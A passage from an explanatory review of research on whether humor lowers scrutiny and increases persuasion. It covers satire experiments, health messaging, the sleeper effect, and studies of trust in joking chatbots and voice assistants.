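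In the second study, 204 students received funny or serious texts that made matching points, based on material by the comedian Chris Rock. This tested cause and effect better because the researchers chose which texts were funny instead of relying on students' own sense of humor. They also asked for the students' opinions again a week later, in case students remembered the points but forgot that they had dismissed them as jokes. They found some evidence of this delayed persuasion, known as the sleeper effect. But the study was small. Even with an even split between funny and serious texts, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

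### Arguing less or agreeing more?

The Maher study can't show that laughing makes people argue less, because students who already liked Maher would probably have found him funnier and raised fewer objections even if his jokes had no effect. Prior opinions do seem to affect how people respond to satire. *At odds* (Boukes and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which the part of the satire's effect that came from people finding it funny was particularly strong among those who already shared its view or knew little about the subject.

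The students who laughed most were not the ones who agreed with Maher most at the end. This counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that students laughed mainly because they agreed with him. But they could have liked him in general without sharing his view on this issue.

The measure of counterarguing has a separate problem, because scores depended partly on whether students agreed with the message. Suppose two people read a chatbot's case for new streetlights. One checks every step, finds nothing wrong and agrees, while the other agrees without checking. Both would get low scores for counterarguing, although only one failed to scrutinize the argument. A fall in such a score may mean that people have become less critical, or just that they liked what they read.

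Irony makes the scores even harder to interpret. In *Using humor to engage the public on climate change*, *The Onion*'s mock claim that global warming is a hoax drew more counterarguing. But the extra objections might show that viewers had understood the joke, because someone who objected that global warming is real would be disputing the literal message while agreeing with the satirists.

Being absorbed in a message can also have a different effect from being amused by it. Boukes and colleagues found that young adults, compared with older people, were more absorbed in satire than in regular news. Absorption reduced their counterarguing and turned them against the satire's target, but finding the satire funny made people more favorable to the target. A long game with a chatbot might absorb a user more than a string of puns would, even if the puns got more laughs.

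### Unable to object or not bothering to

In *The Privileged Role of the Late-Night Joke* (2008), Dannagal Young proposed a different reason why jokes might escape scrutiny. Political jokes often leave their main claim unsaid. If a comedian says that a senator can't wait to read his own autobiography, the joke makes sense only if the listener supplies the idea that the senator didn't write it. Young argued that working out the claim takes mental effort that the listener could otherwise use to question whether it's true, an idea known as the resource allocation hypothesis.

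A chapter on political humor in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* cites both Young and Nabi's team for the finding that humor reduces scrutiny of a joke's premise, but says the reason remains unclear. The reason affects how much control listeners have. Listeners who go easy on a claim because they have decided to treat it as a joke can still decide to take it seriously, but they have less choice if understanding the joke has used up their attention.

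Young later tested both explanations with LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues in *Humor Works in Funny Ways* (2014). They expected people to discount gentle satire as a joke and to find harsh satire harder to process. They also asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I was looking for flaws in the political arguments made in the video". A single question is a crude measure, but this one does measure scrutiny separately from agreement with the message.

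Their first experiment included 94 students who could see and hear the videos. Some watched a gentle cartoon about American health insurance, with characters such as Denial Crocodile, and others watched a grim, angry one with stick figures. A third group watched *Tom and Jerry*. As expected, students discounted the gentle satire more and found the harsh satire harder to process. The harsh satire group also reported looking for flaws the least, averaging 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for the gentle satire group.

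But the students who watched *Tom and Jerry* averaged 3.62, although the cartoon contained no political arguments. This casts doubt on the measure. The students may have been guessing what the question meant, or describing how they usually watch videos.

The second experiment, with 168 people, used real television clips that aired on June 28, 2012. Jon Stewart's clip was the gentle satire and Stephen Colbert's was the harsh satire. Both covered the Supreme Court's decision to uphold President Obama's healthcare law. The comparison group watched a nonpolitical comedy segment from *The Tonight Show*. All scores in this table run from 1 to 5.

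| | Set aside as a joke | Hard to process | Looked for flaws | Supported the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle satire (Stewart) | 3.03 | 2.28 | 3.16 | 3.40 |
| Harsh satire (Colbert) | 2.73 | 3.64 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| Comedy without politics | 3.43 | 2.75 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

People who watched Stewart looked for flaws more than those who watched Colbert, but they were also more likely to treat the message as a joke. So people can discount a message and still examine it. Stewart's viewers also supported the law more, so looking for flaws hadn't turned them against it. Across the whole sample, people who looked for flaws more were less likely to agree with the court's decision but no less likely to support the law.

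Colbert's low score for flaw-finding fits Young's explanation, since Colbert's viewers also found the political points hardest to think about. The score could also reflect his act, in which he played a conservative host who made bad arguments on purpose. A viewer who understands this has little reason to look for the flaws. Neither experiment included a serious version of the same arguments, so LaMarre and colleagues could compare kinds of satire but could not show whether satire lowers scrutiny.

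Playful rapport is more like Stewart's gentle clip than Colbert's harsh one. A chatbot's puns are usually easy to understand, so they probably leave users plenty of attention for the rest of the answer. Layered irony would be more likely to use up that attention.

### Satirical news with and without the jokes

A much larger set of experiments did include serious versions. In *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, Droog and Burgers (2024) reported six experiments with 3,139 Americans. Everyone read a short, made-up television transcript about climate change, student debt or Brexit. The transcripts gave some general information and ended with either a joke or a serious line that made a similar point.

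Some jokes were comparisons, such as one likening student debt to herpes because almost everybody has it and you eventually have to tell your partner. Others were exaggerations, such as the claim that people would still be paying off their loans after a thousand years in heaven. In the serious version, they would still be paying well into middle age. Droog and Burgers attributed the jokes to Trevor Noah, then the host of *The Daily Show*. They attributed the serious versions to Noah for some readers and, in all but the climate experiments, to the NBC newsreader Lester Holt for others.

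The first three experiments, with 1,571 people, measured discounting (for example, whether people thought the host was just joking) and mental effort. These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Climate change | Student debt | Brexit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah, joking comparison | 3.06 | 3.30 | 3.46 |
| Noah, joking exaggeration | 3.22 | 2.95 | 3.85 |
| Noah, serious line | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.79 |
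| Holt, serious line | Not tested | 1.85 | 2.24 |

Jokes clearly increased discounting. When Droog and Burgers pooled the three experiments in a small meta-analysis, the correlation between reading a joke and discounting the message was .44. But every average in the table is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even people who read a joke disagreed, on average, that the message was just a joke.

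Mental effort didn't change. Its pooled correlation with reading a joke was −.04, which could easily be noise. This is only weak evidence against Young's explanation, because Droog and Burgers asked people how hard the message was to think about, and people may not notice small changes in effort. The comparisons also came with explanations, so readers didn't have to work out what debt had in common with herpes.

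Jokes made almost no difference to readers' opinions either, with a pooled correlation of .03. Droog and Burgers think this is because two effects canceled out. On the same scale as a correlation, they estimate that jokes increased agreement by 0.23 by making the message funnier and reduced it by 0.15 by making people discount the message. Neither effect explained a further reduction of 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

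The total effect is more certain than the two paths that make it up, because the researchers could randomly assign the jokes but not readers' responses to them. Someone who already worried about student debt might enjoy the joke more and be slower to dismiss it, which would make the two paths look stronger than they are. Droog and Burgers call for experiments that change these responses directly.

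The researchers had expected discounting to increase agreement, on the theory that people don't bother to argue with a joke. Instead, the more people discounted the message, the less they agreed with it. The researchers didn't measure counterarguing, so they couldn't tell whether people who discounted the message had raised objections or just hadn't treated the joke as a reason to believe anything.

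The other three experiments used the same transcripts to study emotions. Jokes made readers a little happier and a little less angry and worried. Readers who were less worried were also less convinced that the issue was a problem. If a chatbot jokes while correctly warning a user about a drug interaction, the warning might similarly be less convincing, even if the user doesn't object to it.

### Jokes about organ donation and vaccines

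Health researchers have tested whether jokes can reduce resistance to well-meant advice. Betsch, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the willingness to participate in organ donation through humorous health communication*, first surveyed 3,964 people at live shows by the German physician and comedian Eckart von Hirschhausen. The audience in Erfurt heard a ten-minute segment on organ donation that the audience in Leipzig did not. In Erfurt, people who found the segment funnier reported slightly less reactance (a correlation of −.19) and barely less counterarguing (−.08). These correlations have the same weakness as those in the Maher study, since von Hirschhausen's fans may have been less inclined to argue with him.

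The team then ran a laboratory experiment in which 144 students listened to a funny or a neutral podcast by von Hirschhausen. Both gave the same information about organ donation, but the funny version lasted about seven and a half minutes and the neutral one about four. Students rated the funny podcast 5.24 out of 7 for funniness and the neutral one 2.29.

The researchers measured counterarguing with a single statement, "I questioned some statements", which is closer to scrutiny than a question about agreement would be. For each additional point of funniness, students scored 0.24 points lower on this seven-point question, so the 2.94-point difference in funniness between the podcasts corresponds to about 0.7 points less questioning. Students who questioned less had slightly more favorable attitudes, but the jokes' effect on attitudes through reduced questioning was only about 0.1 points on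 a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant.

Betsch and colleagues conclude that humor reduced reactance in both studies. The podcast evidence is weaker than that suggests, because higher ratings of funniness were not significantly associated with lower reactance.

The podcasts were about equally effective at improving students' attitudes and their scores on seven factual questions, such as whether a brain-dead person can wake up again. The funny podcast's only advantage was that it reduced students' fears about donation slightly more. So the jokes didn't stop students from learning correct information. But the funny podcast contained no deliberate errors, so the experiment can't show whether laughing students would have been worse at noticing them.

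In the vaccination experiment in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, the ball-pit joke caused more reactance than it removed. But the researchers measured reactance by asking about anger and negative thoughts, which could include irritation with the joke as well as objections to getting vaccinated.

The joke also replaced a sentence saying that all approved vaccines were highly effective, so some of the extra reactance could have come from losing that reassurance. Funniness and reactance both had small effects on people's attitudes to vaccination. The joke's funniness improved attitudes by an estimated 0.09 points out of 7, while the extra reactance worsened them by an estimated 0.16 points. The joke may also have improved attitudes by about half a point in other ways, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

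### When the claim isn't part of the joke

In comedy and satire, the joke usually contains the claim. A listener who dismisses the line about the senator's autobiography also dismisses the suggestion that he didn't write it. An assistant's joke more often accompanies a serious claim. In the imagined chat about animals and mirrors, the user can dismiss the remark about elephants' good looks and still accept the wrong answer, because they asked a factual question and have no reason to think the answer was a joke.

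Comedy viewers and people who use chatbots also start with different expectations. According to *When Jokes Won't Do* (Blog of the APA, 2026), comedy viewers expect someone to be trying to make them laugh, and late-night hosts shift to emotions such as fear or anger when they want to be serious. People who ask an assistant a factual question expect it to be serious unless it appears to be joking, so they are likely to take its claims at face value.

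Joking could be riskier with an assistant than on a comedy show. In the satirical news experiments, finding the message funny increased agreement, but discounting offset much of that gain. It would not do so if users liked a chatbot more for its jokes, raised fewer objections and had no reason to discount its answers. Removing the discounting path from Droog and Burgers's estimates would raise the total effect from roughly zero to about 0.17. This assumes the other effects would stay the same, which is doubtful because the jokes in the satire made the point themselves, while a pun beside a chatbot's answer gives the user no extra reason to believe it.

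Discounting might also spread from the joke to the serious claim. Droog and Burgers found a hint of this when they showed some readers the same serious line attributed to either Noah or Holt. In the Brexit experiment, readers discounted the line by 0.55 points more, out of 7, when it came from Noah. In the student debt experiment, the difference was 0.31 points and wasn't statistically significant. Noah's reputation as a comedian may have made even his serious remarks seem less serious, although the two men differ in other ways. A chatbot that jokes constantly might get a similar reputation, and users might then be more careful with everything it tells them.

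Evidence on jokes that accompany something else is mixed. The peppermint jokes blocked students' resistance, but they accompanied brands rather than claims. The vaccination joke accompanied a serious instruction and provoked resistance. But it also made its own claim, that people needn't worry about what was in the vaccine, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a joke that accompanies a message from the effect of a joke that makes a claim.

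Chatbots sometimes make jokes that contain claims too. Suppose a user asks whether to take huge doses of vitamin C, and the chatbot replies that they would have the most expensive urine in town. The joke makes sense only if the body gets rid of vitamin C it can't use, and the user may accept this without questioning it. This joke is closer to the ones Young studied, and the user might discount it as well.

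Users may also misjudge which parts of a playful answer are serious. Wombats do produce cube-shaped droppings, but a user who was told this during banter with a chatbot could easily take it for a joke and dismiss it. If users dismissed claims for sounding silly and accepted them for sounding serious, banter could make them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones without changing how many answers they accepted overall.

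## Does humor leave people more persuaded, and does the effect last?

On average, a funny message persuades people slightly more than a serious one. There is little evidence that the advantage grows with time. These averages don't show whether people thought less carefully about the funny message, because a joke can also persuade people by getting their attention.

### How much difference a joke makes

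*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 89 studies to estimate an average effect. The first column of numbers in this table gives the paper's correlations. The other columns translate each correlation into plainer terms, assuming that equal numbers of people received the funny and serious versions and that their scores followed a bell curve.

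| Outcome | Correlation with humor | Share of variation explained | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that a random person in the funny group outscores one in the serious group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 1.7% | 0.26 | 57% |
| Knowledge | .23 | 5.3% | 0.47 | 63% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 1.4% | 0.24 | 57% |
| Intentions | .09 | 0.8% | 0.18 | 55% |

If humor made no difference, the last column would be 50 percent in every row. Humor explains less than 2 percent of the variation in how persuaded people were, which is normal for this kind of research because most choices about how to present a message have small effects. According to *Quantitative evaluation of persuasive appeals using comparative meta-analysis* (2016), ads that use sex or humor tend to work better than ads that use fear or rational argument, although all these effects are weaker than earlier research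 had suggested.

A small effect on opinion could still matter to someone taking advice. If joking had made the car buyers who saw only the AI's overall verdict 0.26 standard deviations more willing to accept its advice, right or wrong, they would have accepted about 76 percent of the right advice instead of 68 percent, and about 66 percent of the wrong advice instead of 56 percent. The researchers saw similar increases when they added separate verdicts and explanations. But the humor studies mostly measured opinions and intentions, and nobody knows whether the 0.26 figure applies to accepting a chatbot's answers.

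Advertising research shows that funny ads attract attention and put people in a better mood. They improve opinions of the ad about twice as much as opinions of the brand. They also make people somewhat more willing to buy, even though they make the source seem less credible. A user might likewise rate a joking chatbot as less trustworthy on a questionnaire and still follow more of its suggestions.

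### When jokes persuade more, and when they persuade less

Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then fell. Greijdanus and van der Voorn (2022), in *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, summarize the lesson as being funny but not too funny. This may be because humor persuades best when it excites people moderately, as the psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought. Droog and Burgers found little sign of this in their satirical news experiments, where jokes made readers slightly more excited but the excitement had almost no effect on their opinions. However, their readers reported very little excitement to begin with, so the experiments hardly tested the effect of high excitement.

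In advertising, opinions of the brand keep improving as the ads get funnier, so the inverted U may depend on the subject. A very funny snack ad can work even if people remember little except that they enjoyed it, but a very funny explanation of a pension plan may leave them remembering the wrong thing. It is too early to assume that a chatbot becomes less persuasive once its jokes become very funny.

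Greijdanus and van der Voorn report that humor related to the message tends to persuade people whether or not they care much about the issue, while unrelated humor seems to work only on people who don't care much. This fits the theory that people rely on cues such as likability when they have little reason to think carefully. By this account, a random pun might sway someone idly asking about elephants but not someone choosing a mortgage. A joke about mortgages could sway the person choosing one, perhaps because it keeps their attention on the subject.

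Humor also has weaker effects in health than in other areas. Greijdanus and van der Voorn suggest that this is because people think longer about health decisions than about what to buy. This is only partly reassuring for chatbots, because a person who asks one about a headache may want a quick answer.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Nicholas Carcioppolo and his students used a survey and an experiment to identify which audience segments are more or less open to humorous persuasion. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (University of Miami School of Communication, 2026), which describes the work, sums up the answer as "It depends on the audience." If jokes strongly influence some users and irritate others, a pooled correlation of .13 describes neither group well. Chatbot users also choose whether to keep bantering, so those who see the most jokes may be the ones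 jokes influence most.

### Satire compared with what?

Pooled results for satire depend on what the comparison group saw. Burgers and Brugman combined data from 22,969 people in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022). They compared satirical news with regular news that contained similar information, and separately with messages that had no relevant information.

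People learned more from satire than from irrelevant messages, but no more than from regular news, so the jokes don't seem to add much to what people learn from the information. Compared with regular news, satire put people in a better mood and made them more likely to discount the message. The evidence that satire persuaded people was limited. Its effects on persuasion were stronger among students and among Republicans, and when the satire was on television or aimed at people or other social actors.

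In *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), Dobmeier and colleagues pooled 33 studies of political satire, with 7,469 people, and found no overall persuasive advantage. This can be reconciled with the small positive effect that Walter and colleagues found, because satire is only one kind of humor and often attacks things that part of the audience supports. It also tends to put its point inside the joke, which can lead people to dismiss both.

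Satire can still damage a person's reputation. In an experiment described in Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism*, people watched videos that either satirized or directly criticized a target, such as the football player Tom Brady over his part in a scandal. Both groups rated the videos as equally critical, but those who watched satire rated the target's reputation lower. This fits Burgers and Brugman's finding that satire persuades more when it is aimed at someone. The result is less relevant to a chatbot that tells harmless jokes while answering questions about history or taxes.

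### Health messages and corrections of false claims

Recent reviews give qualified support to humor in health messages. *Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026) covers 62 experiments from 48 articles. Humor influenced people's attitudes and behavior, and it seemed particularly useful for people who lacked the motivation or ability to think about a health message. It could also ease distress about an illness or treatment. But the reviewers advise caution when the audience is young people or parents, and when a condition is severe, high-risk or affects vulnerable groups. They also report that humor's effects depend partly on argument strength, anxiety and reactance, so a joke may not have the same effect in every message.

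Hu, Ngai and Koon (2026), in *Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, reviewed 32 studies of messages from health professionals, organizations and researchers. Nineteen examined engagement, such as views, likes, comments and shares, and 18 found that humor increased it. The exception, a study of videos about depression and anxiety from 65 health organizations, found that humorous videos got fewer likes. Higher engagement doesn't establish persuasion, because people can share a joke without believing the claim that comes with it.

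Hu and colleagues also mention research on YouTube comments, which found that humorous anti-smoking videos were less likely to draw favorable thoughts about the message. The comments resemble the thought lists that psychologists collect in the laboratory, but they come only from people who chose to comment. In focus groups, Australian teenage girls said that humor in messages about exercise was uncool and showed that the sender was trying too hard. A chatbot that jokes could easily make the same impression.

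Humor can also help correct false beliefs. Some of the experiments that Hu and colleagues reviewed used it to counter misinformation about the HPV vaccine. In an article on satirical fact-checks, the National Communication Association cites evidence that corrections based on logic are more credible to dismissive audiences, while humorous ones work better for people who already believe the false information. This may be because people who believe a false claim expect a correction to be hostile, and a joke makes it feel less like an attack.

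A joke that helps someone accept a true correction makes their belief more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make them a better judge of evidence. They might have accepted an equally funny false correction just as readily. To find out, researchers would need to give people humorous "corrections" of both true and false claims and see whether humor increased acceptance of both.

### How a dismissed message can persuade people later

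Persuasion usually fades. The sleeper effect is an exception, in which a message that people initially resisted becomes more persuasive with time. The idea comes from research on American soldiers in World War II. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. Soldiers who had seen the film differed more in their opinions from those who hadn't after nine weeks than after five days.

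Hovland's team first thought that people remembered a message but forgot that it came from a source they distrusted. In later experiments, however, people could still name the source when asked. The researchers then proposed that the link between the message and its source weakens. Someone might remember a claim about streetlights and remember reading a lamp manufacturer's brochure, but not think of the brochure when the claim comes to mind.

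Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and their colleagues ran 17 more experiments that varied whether people received the reason for doubt, called a discounting cue, before or after the message. The sleeper effect mostly appeared when the cue came afterward. They suggested that the message and the cue have opposing effects that wear off at different speeds. What people learn first tends to influence them for longer, so a message that comes before the cue can still persuade them after the doubt has faded.

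Agreement can rise after a discounted message without a true sleeper effect. In this table of invented figures, people rate from 1 to 9 how much they agree with replacing a town's streetlights.

| | Right after the message | Several weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| People who received no message | 4 | 4 |
| People who took the message seriously | 6 | 5 |
| Dismissed as a joke, absolute sleeper effect | 4 | 5 |
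| Dismissed as a joke, relative sleeper effect | 5 | 5 |
| Dismissed as a joke, boomerang that wears off | 3 | 4 |

In an absolute sleeper effect, agreement rises among people who dismissed the message and rises less, or not at all, among people who never received it. A relative sleeper effect can occur without any rise, if the message keeps its influence on people who dismissed it but loses influence on those who took it seriously. In the last row, the joke annoyed people enough to turn them against the streetlights, and they then drifted back to the view they would have held without the message. Without a comparison group, an experimenter could easily mistake this for delayed persuasion.

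Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the research and found that messages people had reason to doubt became more persuasive over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had a strong initial impact. Weak arguments have nothing to persuade people with once the doubt fades, while a message that meets only weak doubt persuades people immediately and has little room to gain. The gain was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after the message.

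### Could a user come to believe something they laughed off?

Walter and colleagues found no support for a sleeper effect of humor, in which a humorous message becomes more persuasive over time. Nabi and colleagues found some signs of one after a week, but they had far fewer studies to draw on. The effect seems plausible because people may discount a message as "only a joke" and later forget that reason.

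This may be because jokes rarely meet the conditions. Many contain no argument that would persuade anyone later. People may also discount funny messages so little at first that persuasion can't increase much when the discounting fades. In the satirical news experiments, even readers who had seen a joke disagreed, on average, that the host was only joking.

The chatbot's joke that huge doses of vitamin C would give a user the most expensive urine in town ends with the punchline, which is the right time for a discounting cue. But after 20 minutes of banter, the user already expects jokes before reading the claim. An unexpected joke from a serious chatbot would therefore be more likely to cause a sleeper effect than another joke from a playful one. The joke also gives no reason to believe the claim, and the user would have to think about vitamins rather than just enjoy the remark, so delayed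 belief is possible but not very likely.

The bigger risk may be that people simply learn the factual claims in a joke. Miczo and Zhao discuss a 2016 joke by Conan O'Brien, who said that Donald Trump had dropped to second place in a national poll but was still first among Germans of the 1930s. Listeners can dismiss the part about Germans and still take the poll result as news. They don't need to forget anything for this to happen, because they never doubted the poll result.

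The same could happen with the chatbot's wrong answer about elephants and mirrors. The strongest pooled effect is on knowledge, and if humor helps people retain false statements as well as true ones, it could make a chatbot's errors more memorable.

### What persuasion reveals about scrutiny

A joke could persuade people by lowering their guard, or by getting a bored reader to pay attention and notice that the arguments are good. The pooled correlation of .13 could reflect both effects, so it doesn't measure how much jokes lower people's guard.

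*How Humorous Posts Influence Engagement With Political Posts on Social Media* reports an experiment in which 286 people watched a recorded newsfeed where political posts appeared among either humorous or non-humorous posts. When the surrounding posts were humorous, people with low political involvement paid more attention, thought more about the political posts and learned more from them. The extra attention and thought may explain why they learned more. This setup is closer to playful rapport than satire is, because the jokes were separate from the serious claims. However, thinking more about a post does not necessarily mean questioning it more.

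Other evidence suggests that jokes persuade mainly through feelings. In *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news*, people in a laboratory watched three satirical or three regular news videos on the same topics while researchers took physiological measurements and asked about their responses. The satire changed how people thought and felt, but it influenced their opinions mainly by causing positive emotions. Advertising research also finds that feelings play the largest role, though it finds that jokes reduce objections by distracting people and draw their thoughts away from the product's merits. So the same modest gain in persuasion could occur because readers are paying more attention, are in a better mood, or are too distracted to object.

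Humor could also lower scrutiny without increasing persuasion overall, because its other effects could offset any resulting gain in agreement. In Droog and Burgers's three experiments on emotions, jokes had almost no overall effect on opinions (a correlation of −.01). The researchers estimate that jokes increased agreement by 0.16 by being funny and by 0.06 by making readers less angry, but reduced it by 0.18 by making them less worried. Discounting had a similar masking effect in their other experiments.

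Lower scrutiny could also leave average persuasion little changed if humor helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones, as it did in Cline and Kellaris's ads. A meta-analysis that averaged over both kinds of argument might then find little effect.

Few experiments are designed to separate these possibilities. In the latest version of their review, Miczo and Zhao examined 47 experiments on humor in media other than advertising and found that 26 simply compared funny material with unfunny material. Most had participants rate how funny the material was. They point out that recognizing a joke, understanding it, enjoying it and agreeing with it are different responses, and a single rating of funniness doesn't distinguish between them. A user might enjoy a chatbot's joke about its own mistakes without agreeing that it makes many.

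The pooled results are weak evidence against the idea that jokes mainly stop people from thinking about a message. Health campaigns generally give sound advice, so if that were the main effect, the funny versions should usually have done worse than the serious ones. They tend to do slightly better. Either jokes don't reduce thinking much in these settings, or people's enjoyment makes up for the persuasion lost when they think less about good arguments. Enjoyment could also make a chatbot's bad advice more persuasive, and thinking less wouldn't offset that, because bad advice has no good arguments for people to overlook.

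## Do people trust a chatbot or robot more when it jokes?

The evidence so far suggests that people usually don't trust a chatbot or robot more when it jokes, although they often enjoy it more. In the most detailed study of trust, people's ratings of a voice assistant dropped sharply when it joked and then recovered. The few experiments that measured whether people followed a joking machine's suggestions had conflicting results. No experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot's jokes lead people to accept more of its wrong answers.

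In the 1990s, researchers began testing computers that joke. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) recount in *A funny companion* that schoolchildren gave low ratings to computer-written jokes in 1994. In 1999, Morkes, Kernal and Nass reported that people felt less sociable and found humor less amusing when they dealt with a computer than when they used one to talk to another person. In 2013, Niculescu and colleagues found that humor could make an artificial agent in a hotel seem friendlier, but not necessarily more trustworthy.

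Some of these results, and the jokes used in them, may be out of date. In a later experiment, people who didn't know who had written each joke rated those by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as those by humans. People can also find a joke just as funny when they know it comes from a machine. Rao and colleagues had two groups, 57 Mandarin speakers in total, read the same puns, which supposedly came from a chatbot for one group and from another person for the other. The groups found them about equally funny.

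The researchers also recorded a brain response called the N400, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. Puns increased this response less when people thought a chatbot had written them, which might mean that people put less effort into noticing and making sense of the odd word. People who already considered chatbots trustworthy had a smaller N400 to everything the chatbot supposedly wrote, including plain sentences. This might mean that they missed more oddities, but a smaller N400 can also mean that the words were easier to understand. The puns also can't explain these people's trust, since they held it before reading them.

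### Liking a chatbot that jokes

Companies want to know whether jokes please customers, so much of the research measures satisfaction. *The Influence of Chatbot Humour on Consumer Evaluations of Services* (Shin, Bunosso and Levine, 2023) reports three experiments, which found that people were more satisfied with a service chatbot when it used humor. Humor from a human agent did not have this effect. The researchers think jokes make a chatbot seem more human and the exchange more interesting. Jokes would do less for a human agent, who already seems human.

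The timing of the joke matters too. *When should chatbots express humor?* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reported four experiments on online customer service. Jokes during casual chat entertained customers and made them more satisfied, but jokes made while the chatbot was helping with a task distracted customers and made them less satisfied.

Xie and colleagues show that people can find jokes in the middle of a task distracting, but we can't tell from satisfaction ratings whether the distraction affects their judgment of the answer. If these jokes distract people as the sums did in the experiment on student fees, a user could be annoyed with the chatbot and still miss its mistake.

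Dregger and colleagues compared several kinds of humor in a film-recommendation chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed different versions to use affiliative, self-defeating or aggressive humor, or to be serious. A comparison group used GPT-4o with no personality instructions. The final sample was 172 people, each of whom had exchanged at least five turns with one version.

| Version of the chatbot | Average satisfaction |
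|---|---|
| Aggressive humor | 2.77 |
| Affiliative humor | 3.51 |
| Serious | 3.69 |
| No personality instructions | 3.68 |

The aggressive version scored about one standard deviation below the version with no personality instructions. Affiliative humor, the main kind in playful rapport, brought no improvement. But each group had only about 30 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 points in favor of the version with no personality instructions to 0.3 points in favor of the affiliative one. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the interaction.

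People had trouble telling some of the humor styles apart. They gave the self-defeating chatbot almost the same score for affiliative humor (3.47) as for self-defeating humor (3.49). So when a chatbot jokes about its own mistakes, users may take the joke as friendly more than as a warning that the chatbot is unreliable.

GPT-4o without personality instructions scored about as low for sense of humor as the version told to be serious. Users of an assistant like that would mostly have to start the banter themselves. The experiment couldn't show whether jokes made users worse at spotting errors, because its task, choosing a film, is largely a matter of taste.

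### Trust from one second to the next

Most studies measure trust once, after the conversation is over. Researchers in Germany instead tracked it second by second while people watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video of a person asking a voice assistant about nutritional supplements. The researchers wrote the whole dialogue and scattered a few jokes and empathic remarks among factual answers. They used footage of Project Debater, a little-known IBM system, and gave it a slightly robotic female voice.

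In the laboratory part of the study, 36 people watched a video and imagined they were asking the questions. As they watched, they moved a slider between 0 (not trustworthy at all) and 100 (very trustworthy). Their average rating over the whole video was 66. It fell to between 33 and 39 at the humorous remarks, then quickly recovered. Ratings peaked after the assistant named its sources, drew distinctions or described the risks of supplements. Only one of the four empathic remarks preceded a marked drop, and that drop was smaller.

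The researchers interviewed 15 of the participants to find out why. Many saw the jokes as an imitation of human behavior by a machine that couldn't understand humor. Some thought the jokes were unprofessional, because they expect doctors and scientists to stick to the facts on a serious subject and compared the assistant with them. Others found the jokes unnecessary or distracting. A few found the attempt endearing. One person suspected the jokes were meant to win trust, and trusted the assistant less for it.

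When another participant moved the slider down, it was rarely out of distrust. They found the information about supplements trustworthy but felt that the laughs and short comments didn't fit, so they were usually objecting to the jokes. The quick recoveries in ratings suggest that others may have used the slider in the same way. People seem to have disapproved of a remark for a few seconds and then gone back to listening, rather than deciding to check what the assistant told them.

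The researchers then repeated the ratings online with 503 people, chosen to match the German population in gender, age and education. The average rating was almost the same, at 67, but the drops were smaller. The last joke, in which the assistant made fun of itself, no longer caused a notable drop. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the participants into four groups with similar response patterns.

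| Group | Share of participants | Trustworthiness at the humorous remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted the assistant throughout | 6.8% | About 16, at two of the remarks |
| Moderately trusting, and wary of AI | 30.4% | 44 to 47, at all of them |
| Moderately trusting, and saw the assistant as human-like | 44.3% | 61 to 62, at three of them |
| Trusted the assistant highly throughout | 18.5% | No notable drop |

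The most trusting group was also the youngest. Its members had the most experience with such assistants and the best opinion of AI, and they rated this one funnier and more human-like than the other groups did. So the jokes gave no reason for caution to the people who might most need one. Enjoying the humor may have raised their trust, or they may have enjoyed it because they already liked AI. We can't tell from the ratings which is true, because everyone saw the same video.

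If experience with AI makes people less likely to disapprove of a joke, the drops should shrink as more people use chatbots daily. The researchers expect some of the skeptics to become more accepting with exposure. The study took place in the summer of 2024, and half of the laboratory participants had little or no experience with voice assistants.

The study had no version of the video without the jokes, so it can't show whether they lowered trust overall or only for a few seconds at a time. The researchers also point out that participants had only one slider for both trusting the assistant and liking it, so they may have mixed up the two. More importantly for playful rapport, the participants didn't joke with the assistant themselves. They listened to jokes it made to somebody else, on a subject where they wanted facts. Someone who has just teased a chatbot has invited a joke in return,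 and is less likely to find it unprofessional.

People might also like jokes better when they don't pretend to come from a human. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built an AI stand-up comedian that joked about being an AI. Audiences found it funnier than a standard GPT comedian in tests with 32 people. Such jokes would address the complaint about imitation, but not the complaint that jokes have no place in an answer about supplements.

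### Doing what a joking machine suggests

People can be persuaded by a machine even when they rate it as less trustworthy. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to chatbots that raised money for charity. The chatbots differed in outlook, authority and style of reasoning, but none was designed to be funny. People rated the pessimistic ones as less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. But people who trusted their chatbot more were also more likely to give, so the pessimistic chatbots evidently raised money in some other way, perhaps by making people feel bad. Jokes might also affect people's trust in a chatbot differently from how they affect behavior.

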